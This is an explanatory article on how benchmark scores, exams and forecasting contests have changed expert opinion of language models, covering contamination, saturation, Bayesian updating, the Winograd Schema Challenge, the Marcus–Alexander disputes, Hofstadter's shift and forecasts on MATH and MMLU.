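# How benchmark and exam results change expert views of what language models can do

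## How a test score bears on a judgement of ability

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People now use them to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Researchers judge them mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare one AI system with another. The best score any system has reached by a given date is called the state of the art. Benchmark results have become the main evidence in a long argument about what the models can do. Linguists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have said that language models lack some ability, such as common sense, and have then seen a model pass a test of it. Some of them changed their minds. Others decided that the test was poor, and many had never stated their view precisely enough for anyone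 to tell whether it had changed.

Benchmarks changed opinion in AI long before language models existed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that in 1987 the most advanced systems did no better than simple statistical methods on the first speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and that this result helped cause a slump in interest and funding. Funding returned after a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

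### Benchmarks and exams written for people

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a task, a metric and the phenomenon they stand for. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Most disputes concern the link between task and phenomenon. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The AIME, an American mathematics competition taken without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, makes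 the general point that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability does not mean a model is better than them at that ability.

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 38.2% of benchmarks reused human exams or other existing material. An exam written for people is a small sample of questions that examiners choose because a candidate who has misunderstood the subject will probably get them wrong. Examiners can do this because they know how people misunderstand the subject.

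*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal condition for inferring understanding from a test score. A set of questions about a concept is a "keystone" if, of all the ways people actually interpret the concept, only the correct one leads to the right answer on every question. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Passing a keystone shows that a model understands the concept only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. A model that can go wrong in ways that no person does can pass and still have the concept wrong.

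To test this, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of given examples, where guessing would misclassify half. These models are now old, and the rates are no guide to current ones. One can also doubt the premise, since plenty of students recite definitions that they cannot use. Still, the unevenness has persisted. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the top model on one benchmark read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people, although a person who can sit a professional exam can be expected to read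 a clock.

Scores differ in a further way, which Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, take from the theory of human testing. The classical model there is:

score = true ability + random error

When people take a test, the error in their scores averages out over many questions because their slips are random. A model's errors are often systematic, because the wording of a question, the software settings and the surrounding text can each push the score in one direction. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for each to the equation. A longer test will not remove a shift caused by the settings, since they are the same for every question.

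### Leaks, ceilings, settings and comparisons

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. A model trained on the answer key to a history quiz will do well on that quiz but no better on the next. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports a substantial change in final performance when full test sets were included late in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given one problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, solved it, and then wrote out the following problems in their original order, with solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. By this method, the researchers found that 96.3% of HumanEval had leaked. When they marked every leaked item wrong across 20 benchmarks, the model's average fell from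 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models tested. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some leaked problems without having seen them. A DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points under the same treatment, so contamination varies a great deal between developers.

The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose makers keep the questions private so that models cannot train on them. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, publishes a leaderboard but only illustrative examples of its questions. An exam that a professor wrote last week also works, as long as nobody has posted it.

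A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. If five models all get 98 or 99 out of 100, the ranking among them is mostly noise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. They add that if a saturated benchmark was valid, the task may count as solved, so saturation makes models harder to rank but may be good evidence that they have the ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) suggests that the way models reach their correct answers still provides some information. When an AI judge compared those answers in pairs, the error in predicting scores on harder questions fell about fivefold. However, AI judges from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer, when these appeared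 in early 2025.

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, time and attempts that testers give a model to bring out what it can do. A model that gets a long calculation wrong in a single reply may get it right with a calculator and three tries. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the surrounding software and the effort put into elicitation can substantially change the same model's score on the same benchmark. Its test procedure was deliberately simple and left out more elaborate search strategies, so it treats its results as a conservative lower bound.

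A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. A model's 70% in chemistry is impressive if doctoral chemists average 65%, but not if school pupils do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge, therefore asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Such details have changed verdicts. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that human participants in one widely used reading benchmark were paid $3.60 an hour, which may explain part of the machines' lead over them. Test conditions can also raise human scores. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, found that 400 people outperformed seven models on simple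 comprehension questions. In response, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reported that when people could not reread the text after seeing the question, their scores fell significantly and one of the models beat them.

### Revising a belief by odds

Probability theory has a rule for how far a result should move a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives it in a form that amounts to this:

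posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

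Suppose an economist thinks there is a 10% chance that a language model can apply supply and demand to new cases. The model then gets an A on one of the economist's old exams. The economist thinks an A is 80% likely if the model has this ability. If it doesn't, an A is still 20% likely, because the exam has been online for years and the model may have memorised the answers. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 4 gives odds of 4/9, or a probability of about 31%. The economist is now more confident that the model has the ability, but still thinks it probably doesn't.

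If the exam is new and unpublished, a model without the ability is much less likely to get an A, and the economist puts that chance at 5%. A model with the ability still has an 80% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16. With the same grade, the economist's odds that the model has the ability now rise to 16/9, or a 64% probability.

A small suspicion of a leak is enough to produce that difference. Suppose a model without the ability gets an A by luck 5% of the time, and always gets one if it has seen the answers. A one-in-six chance that the answers leaked raises its probability of getting an A from 5% to about 20%. The economist also cannot multiply by four again after a second A on another old exam from the same website, because if one exam leaked, the other probably did too.

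An expert's initial estimate matters as much. An economist who began at 1% would reach only 4% after the old exam and 14% after the fresh one, while a colleague who began at 50% would reach 80% and 94%. All of them would be following the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people agree on the likelihoods, any remaining disagreement comes from their prior beliefs. With language models, people often disagree about the likelihoods too, mainly about how much a model could have memorised.

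The same arithmetic shows why a failure can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and a tester types the exam once into a free chatbot, without tools, and gets a C. If a model with the ability would do that badly 70% of the time under those conditions, and a model without it 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.74 and the economist's estimate falls from 50% to 42%. With good prompts, tools and several attempts, a capable model might do that badly only 10% of the time. If the figure for a model without the ability stayed at 95%, the same C would lower the estimate from 50% to just under 10%.

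Weak elicitation is common in published research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models. On a general index of capability, the median paper's models trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was about a third as large among the 746 papers that gave a test date, so guessed dates may account for part of the overall figure. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the studies, and a better model might have failed some of the same tests.

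### Where experts' views are on record

The rule needs a belief from before the test, and experts seldom state one in usable form. Essays and interviews are the richest source because they give reasons, but they are also the vaguest. A writer who says that models lack "real understanding" has not named a score that would count against the claim and, after a surprising result, may remember having been less sure than the old text suggests. The psychologist Steven Pinker is more candid than most in an exchange on his website, *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more …*. He admits that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do. He kept his wider view that such a network would not lead to omniscience, and that expressing intentions is the main goal of human language.

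A bet fixes the wording and date of a prediction, and the loser has to give something up. The economist Bryan Caplan made one about his own exams. But few experts bet, those who do tend to be unusually confident or fond of betting, and each bet covers a single narrow event. Scored forecasts are probabilities that people give in advance and organisers grade afterwards. Researchers can use them to compare domain experts, who specialise in the field of the question, with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. The weakness is that organisers need outcomes they can check, so they ask what score a model will reach on a named benchmark, and a forecaster can get that right whatever their view about understanding.

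Surveys that repeat the same question at intervals reach far more people, but they are subject to selection effects. The people who answer one year may not be those who answered before, and enthusiasts or worriers may be more likely to reply. Unless the organisers follow the same people, the average can change even if no one has changed their mind.

All of these records can mix up what an expert believes models can do now with what the expert believes they will do by some date. A mathematician might say in 2024 that no model can solve a certain class of problem, but that one probably will by 2026. If a model does so in 2026, the mathematician has a new view of current models but no reason to revise the forecast. A colleague who expected the same result in 2040 has to revise both, and should probably bring forward some other dates too. An expert may also accept everything a result shows about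 the current model and still keep an old forecast about where the technology will stop.

### Moving the goalposts

Critics often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. A sceptic names a test as the mark of an ability, a model passes it, and the sceptic then says the test never showed the ability and names a harder one. In terms of the odds rule, the sceptic treated the likelihood ratio as large before the result and as close to 1 after it.

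Sceptics who reject a test after a model does well on it are sometimes right, because the test may have worked only as long as nobody trained for it. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares benchmarks with IQ tests. People who practise parts of an IQ test score higher on it, but their scores then predict less about how they will do on other tasks, and developers can adapt a model to a test far more thoroughly than a coach can adapt a person. The field's oldest test has faced the same objection. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge could not tell its written conversation from a person's, and The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls for a new benchmark in its place. Defenders of the sceptics add that nobody has an exact definition of general intelligence, so any single test is only a stand-in for it.

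If a model is equally likely to pass a test with or without the ability, it is also equally likely to fail with or without it. An expert who dismisses a test for this reason after a model passes it must also give up whatever they concluded from earlier failures on the same test, but few do.

Altering the questions slightly and testing again can also provide useful evidence of the flaw, evidence that doesn't depend on disliking the result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports such a check on 89 programming tasks. When the requirements or starting code were changed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The original scores had overstated what the models could do, but both models still solved more than three-fifths of the altered tasks.

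## Commonsense questions and hand-picked failures, from Winograd schemas to GPT-4

Common sense is the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing, such as that a large object will not fit into a small box. Many researchers doubted that a program could learn it from text alone. Some built a formal test with one right answer to each question, and some wrote short lists of odd questions and published the programs' wrong answers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, did both.

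### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of common sense to replace the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, two of whom helped create the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Levesque modelled the questions on an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema.

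The best-known schema asks what is too large in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A reader picks the trophy, knowing that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. If "small" replaces "large", the answer is the suitcase. The tester shows only one version, chosen at random, so a program that ignores the changed word, for example by always picking the noun nearer to the pronoun, is right half the time. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association could solve, such as one about a racecar that zooms by a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. People get about 95% of the schemas right.

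Davis found that he could write about three schemas an hour, and the set that most researchers used had only 273 sentences. Programs did badly on such questions for years. At the only formal competition, in 2016, six systems tried 60 pronoun problems and the best scored 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the schemas themselves to 2018, at 57.1%. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5%, and in November another team reached 90.1%. Both teams fine-tuned a language model, meaning they trained it further on many pronoun problems like those in the test. The November team had paid online workers to write about 44,000 of them.

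Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the Winograd Schema Challenge had failed at its main purpose. Its creators had assumed that a program would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people use it to do so. Language models instead resolved pronouns using patterns they had learned from text, and there was little evidence that they could reason about everyday matters in general. A fine-tuned model might use what it had learned about containers only to resolve a pronoun. The schemas also left out most of everyday life, including crafts, farming and nearly all reasoning about what other people believe.

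The questions also had flaws. Other researchers found that simple word patterns could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. This explains little of the result, because a system that answered 246 correctly (about 90%) must have solved at least 209 of the other 236 (89%). A second group changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring, and found that performance dropped significantly. That is better evidence against the fine-tuned systems, but the experiments did not cover later models that solve schemas without any training on pronoun problems. Kocijan and colleagues themselves think such models would probably also solve schemas about subjects missing from the collection.

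Some sceptics had rejected the test long before any machine passed it. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis in an email of February 2011 that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Another researcher predicted that year that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it. The test's creators had expected a pass to mean much more, and they call the machines' success "sobering". They lowered their opinion of the test without raising their opinion of the machines. They could still count the failures of 2016 as evidence that those programs lacked a person's common sense, because a program that had it would have passed.

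### The prompts of Marcus and Davis

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another of Kocijan's co-authors, used a looser method to test GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He typed the start of a passage and let the model continue it. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), he reported that GPT-2's continuations gave five as the total of two trophies and one more, 24 as the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each, and Creole as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Mykonos. GPT-2 named the expected language for only one of five lesser-known places, and it scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark of his. Because GPT-2 had almost no built-in knowledge of language or the world, Marcus treated it as an experiment in whether learning from data is enough. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing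 in other approaches.

GPT-3 appeared a few months later. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-3 handled the GPT-2 examples well when the prompt presented them as questions to the physicist Stephen Hawking. Marcus and Davis wrote new examples, which an acquaintance ran for them because OpenAI had not given them access. Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 runs in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. The runs covered about 80 distinct prompts, nearly all at two settings. At one setting GPT-3 always gave its most probable continuation, and at the other it chose with some randomness. Marcus and Davis marked a continuation a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable and flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

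In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued that the drinker was now dead. Marcus and Davis used answers like this in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* to argue that the model had a poor grasp of reality and that nobody could really trust what it wrote.

The tally doesn't measure how often GPT-3 fails on ordinary questions, because Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be hard. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly. They call the totals "essentially meaningless". The answers also depended on the model's settings. When a dining table was too wide for a doorway, GPT-3's most probable continuation was to cut the door in half with a table saw, and the magazine article used this example. At the other setting, the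 model suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on the published failures. In *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he counted between five and seven correct answers out of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was, and 4.5 out of six that the first GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had corrected the published one by hand. Alexander accepted that Marcus might be right that these models lack something essential to intelligence, but argued that none of the examples showed this, because a larger model of the same kind had answered each of them correctly within a year or two.

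Davis and Marcus (2022) objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, they ran 80 of the old prompts on the newer version. It succeeded on 40, failed on 32 and gave flawed answers to eight, so its success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020, but in 2022 it answered five.

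The objection is sound, because a program that gets each question right half the time will get about half of its earlier failures right on a second try without having improved. Marcus and Davis had made a similar selection when they dropped the prompts that AI Dungeon handled well. Their own comparison is also too small to settle much, since the sampling error on the difference is about seven percentage points. They also marked strictly, failing one answer about soup without a spoon only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork.

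Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, granted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change" and argued that critics and defenders should look at whether a kind of failure persists, regardless of how models do on a particular prompt. He offered to bet that within a day of unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He named no failure rate, so the prediction could come true even if a model had improved enormously. But a commenter on Astral Codex Ten later reported that current models handle all the reasoning examples from the GPT-2 essay well.

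### Alexander's bet on images

Alexander had also claimed that larger models would soon fix the mistakes of image generators. OpenAI's 2022 system DALL-E 2 often drew the right objects in the wrong relations. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Surge AI, which labels data for AI developers, compared it to a "bag-of-words model", which takes in the words of a sentence but not how they fit together.

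A reader called Vitor thought a real solution would need an internal model of the world, and bet Alexander $100. They agreed on five prompts, including the fox and a llama with a bell on its tail. For each prompt, the best system of June 2025 would draw ten pictures. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten was right in every detail for at least three of the prompts. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results over the three years.

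| Date | System | Prompts right, out of 5 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Surge AI (Alexander had counted 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the writer Gwern as referee |

Alexander had first declared victory after three months, but his readers objected so strongly that he let outside graders decide. They counted one success where he had counted three, which shows how much a judge with a stake in the result can affect a score, even with fixed prompts. The June 2025 result left no such doubt, because GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first attempt.

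Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that the bet showed AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when Marcus asked it for five figures on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Alexander had found a similar limit himself with a prompt for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball, reading a newspaper and carrying a raven.

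Marcus also reported a success that counts against his suspicion. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. This prompt was about as complicated as the five but not among them, so memorised answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model could probably handle a few relations at once but lost track when there were more. Vitor's prediction was wrong, and Marcus was right that the models of mid-2025 had not solved the problem. Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

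### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In the same month as the first retests, Hofstadter's Economist essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* published nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked when Egypt had been transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-3 gave a date in October 2017. Asked how many parts a violin will break into if a jelly bean lands on it, it answered four. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because the model gave no sign that anything was wrong with the questions. He inferred that there were no concepts behind its words, only a huge amount of absorbed text.

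In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, LessWrong user rictic then tried a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to any question that made no sense, and it often did so correctly. Davis (2022) suspected that the model was instead separating common questions from unusual ones. One commenter's test fits this suspicion, since GPT-3 also answered "yo be real" when asked who President Harding's great-grandparents were. A second commenter reran those questions and had GPT-3 produce 20 continuations each time and keep the most probable. Most of its answers to the obscure questions were then sensible statements that no record exists.

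Another comment explains why the warning makes the task so much easier. In ordinary text, perhaps one question in 10,000 is nonsense, and a warning might raise a reader's expectation to one in three. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a reader who starts from one in 10,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000. A reader who starts from one in three needs a ratio of only eight, which a crude clue such as the word "transported" next to "Egypt" could supply. Rictic had therefore shown that GPT-3 could detect some nonsense when told to look for it, which is less than Hofstadter had asked for. A further comment reports that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, handled Hofstadter's questions without any warning. By then the questions had been public for about six months, so its training data may have included them.

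Hofstadter changed his mind in public in 2023. He told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that it was misleading to call everything chatbots produce meaningless. He relied on a criterion he had worked out decades earlier for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that symbols have meaning when they track things in the real world consistently and over a long time. The random sentence generator he wrote in the 1960s did not meet it, but he thought the new systems largely did. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness, though he did not know how much.

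Hofstadter still reported a failure, a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd, even though 4 is such a number. He treated it as a kind of lapse that was becoming rarer, whereas in 2022 he had taken a model's absurd answers as proof that it had no concepts. He was moved by the speed of progress rather than any single test score, and *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes him as saying that this speed had caught him off guard and felt like an oncoming tsunami.

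Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind was smaller than it looked. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, while critics of language models cited his public scepticism. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his later warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities. He had accepted that the models' words meant something, but he still did not think anyone should rely on them.

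### What a failed prompt can show

Gwern, the pseudonymous writer who refereed Alexander's bet and published long experiments with GPT-3 in 2020, objected to all such lists. He argued that sampling a model's answers can show that it has some knowledge but cannot show that it lacks it. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) makes the same point, that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a wrong answer could mean that the model did not have the fact, that the prompt read like a joke or a piece of fiction, or that random sampling had produced a bad answer. A right answer that is hard to guess has fewer explanations.

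A comment on rictic's post adds another cause. Hofstadter and Bender seem to have asked their questions in a single session, so each absurd answer became part of the text that GPT-3 had to continue, which made another absurd answer the most natural continuation.

The argument has limits, because repeated failure under good elicitation is evidence that a model lacks an ability. The lists from 2020 and 2022 fell well short of that standard. Most prompts were tried only once or twice, in wording the critics had chosen because the models had trouble with it.

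Sceptics reply that an unreliable success is weak evidence too. Guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, but it gets ten out of ten right only about once in 1,000 tries. Marcus adds that one output rarely shows how a system produced it. If a model gives the right dose of a drug in one answer out of twenty, the dose is probably stored somewhere in it, which is enough for Gwern's argument. A doctor would still be right to say that the model cannot be trusted with prescriptions. Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Marcus arises because Alexander asks whether models of this kind can ever do a task, while Marcus asks whether they do it dependably.

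### How people generalise from a model's answers

Both sides also had to guess how a model would do on untried questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this, which they call the "human generalization function". They collected 19,000 examples in which people saw what a model had got right or wrong and judged where else it would succeed, using questions from 79 tasks in the MMLU and BIG-Bench benchmarks. People generalised consistently enough for a program to predict their judgements, but the models' actual successes often did not match those judgements. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, probably because their good answers led people to trust them on questions they still got wrong.

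People seem to expect a machine's abilities to go together as a person's do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar tendency when participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were substantially closer to people's average choices than to GPT-4o's.

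None of these studies was designed to test AI researchers, who may do better than the general public, and the GPT-4o experiment concerned preferences, not ability. Still, the habit they describe would lead people both to underestimate and to overestimate models. A person who cannot count four cookies on four plates will not be able to prove a theorem, so a model that makes such a mistake looks generally incompetent. By the same reasoning, a model that solves graduate problems should answer everyday questions easily, and for several years that inference was wrong too.

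SimpleBench collects everyday questions of this kind, such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, puts advanced high-school students at about 75%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in 2024, scored about half that, although it could do graduate-level mathematics. By March 2026 the first models had roughly reached the human level. Kirgis cautions that developers can train for such a test without improving much else. He also cites a developer who reported playing noughts and crosses with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, on an online whiteboard. The model worked out how to draw its moves by sending commands to the whiteboard's software, but it lost the game.

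## Forecasting contests on MATH, MMLU and later benchmarks

Since 2021, several forecasting contests have recorded what informed people expected of language models before the results came in. Entrants had to give exact numbers, whereas Marcus named no failure rate when he offered to bet on GPT-4's reasoning errors.

### Steinhardt's first contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. He chose four benchmarks, two of which, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. His graduate student Dan Hendrycks had led the work on both.

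MATH consists of problems from competitions for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, and models must produce the answers without options to choose from. *Language models surprised us*, by Ajeya Cotra with Kelsey Piper on Planned Obsolescence, reports that the best model scored about 7% when the benchmark appeared in January 2021. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, but they had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. One reader of the problems thought that many, perhaps most, were routine and that the time limit might explain the students' lower scores.

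The paper that introduced MATH reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what any model could do.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level, many of them from practice papers for real exams. Guessing gives about 25%, and specialists in each subject would score about 90%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020.

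The forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. They assigned probabilities across the full range of possible scores, so Steinhardt could check both their central guess and how uncertain they were. For June 2022, their central forecasts were 12.7% on MATH, up from 6.9%, and 57.1% on MMLU. The best results were 50.3% and about 68%. Both were in the far tail of the forecasts, and the forecasters had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

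The forecasters made their large errors on language models and did better on the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision. On Something Something v2, a test of recognising actions in short videos, they forecast 73.0% and the actual score was somewhat higher. On adversarial CIFAR-10, which uses small images altered to fool the system, they forecast 70.4% and the actual score was somewhat lower. Both results were towards the edge of what the forecasters expected, but within the range they considered realistic.

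The size of the forecasters' error on MATH was partly a matter of luck. Google published the record score, from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If Google had waited a week, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters also underestimated later progress. They expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and by then a model had scored more than 97% on a 500-problem subset.

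In August 2021, Steinhardt wrote that the 52% forecast was surprisingly high and that he was not sure his own range would have included even 50%. He assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, but he wanted to know how they had arrived at the figure. A model passed 50% three years earlier than they expected. Steinhardt thinks most machine learning researchers would have done worse than he did, because he usually expects faster progress than his colleagues. This can't be checked, because hardly any of them had registered a prediction.

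Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the failure. Eli Lifland, a participant who had expected slower progress than the crowd, later estimated a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded.

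Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would reach 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached it in 2022.

With hindsight, there was a case for forecasting a much wider range of scores. One commenter on Steinhardt's results noted that the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Researchers had tried very few models on MATH by 2021, so the low record was weak evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve. Scores in mathematics may also jump, because a model that learns to do basic algebra reliably can then solve many kinds of problem.

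These errors don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI. In a discussion under Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, one person argued that since all the forecasts had been wrong in the same direction, human-level AI would probably also arrive sooner than expected. Someone replied that a few results should not count for too much, because an earlier analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus had pointed the other way. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, says that analysis covered 64 questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. MATH and MMLU are more relevant to language models than a typical Metaculus question, but they are only two benchmarks.

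### The 2023 round

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasons. By the deadline, OpenAI researchers had reached 69.6% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 trained to write out its solutions step by step, and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile.

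The combined forecast on Metaculus was close to Steinhardt's, and he judged it slightly better because it expected a little more progress. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than either, yet the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned that their median of 72.5% was too low, since he estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. On MATH, he thought Hypermind did better than he did, because its range was narrower and still contained the result.

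Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could also check whether they were correct. Most of the improvements he listed had happened, but he had overlooked that developers train larger models on more data, which also raises scores. Having mostly correct reasons is stronger evidence of insight than two good percentiles alone.

The rules also affected the result. The MATH question excluded calculators because the competitions that supplied the problems do, and because a computer can solve many such problems by trying every possible answer. Soon after the deadline, a team that let GPT-4 write and run code reported 84.3%, about 15 points above the official record.

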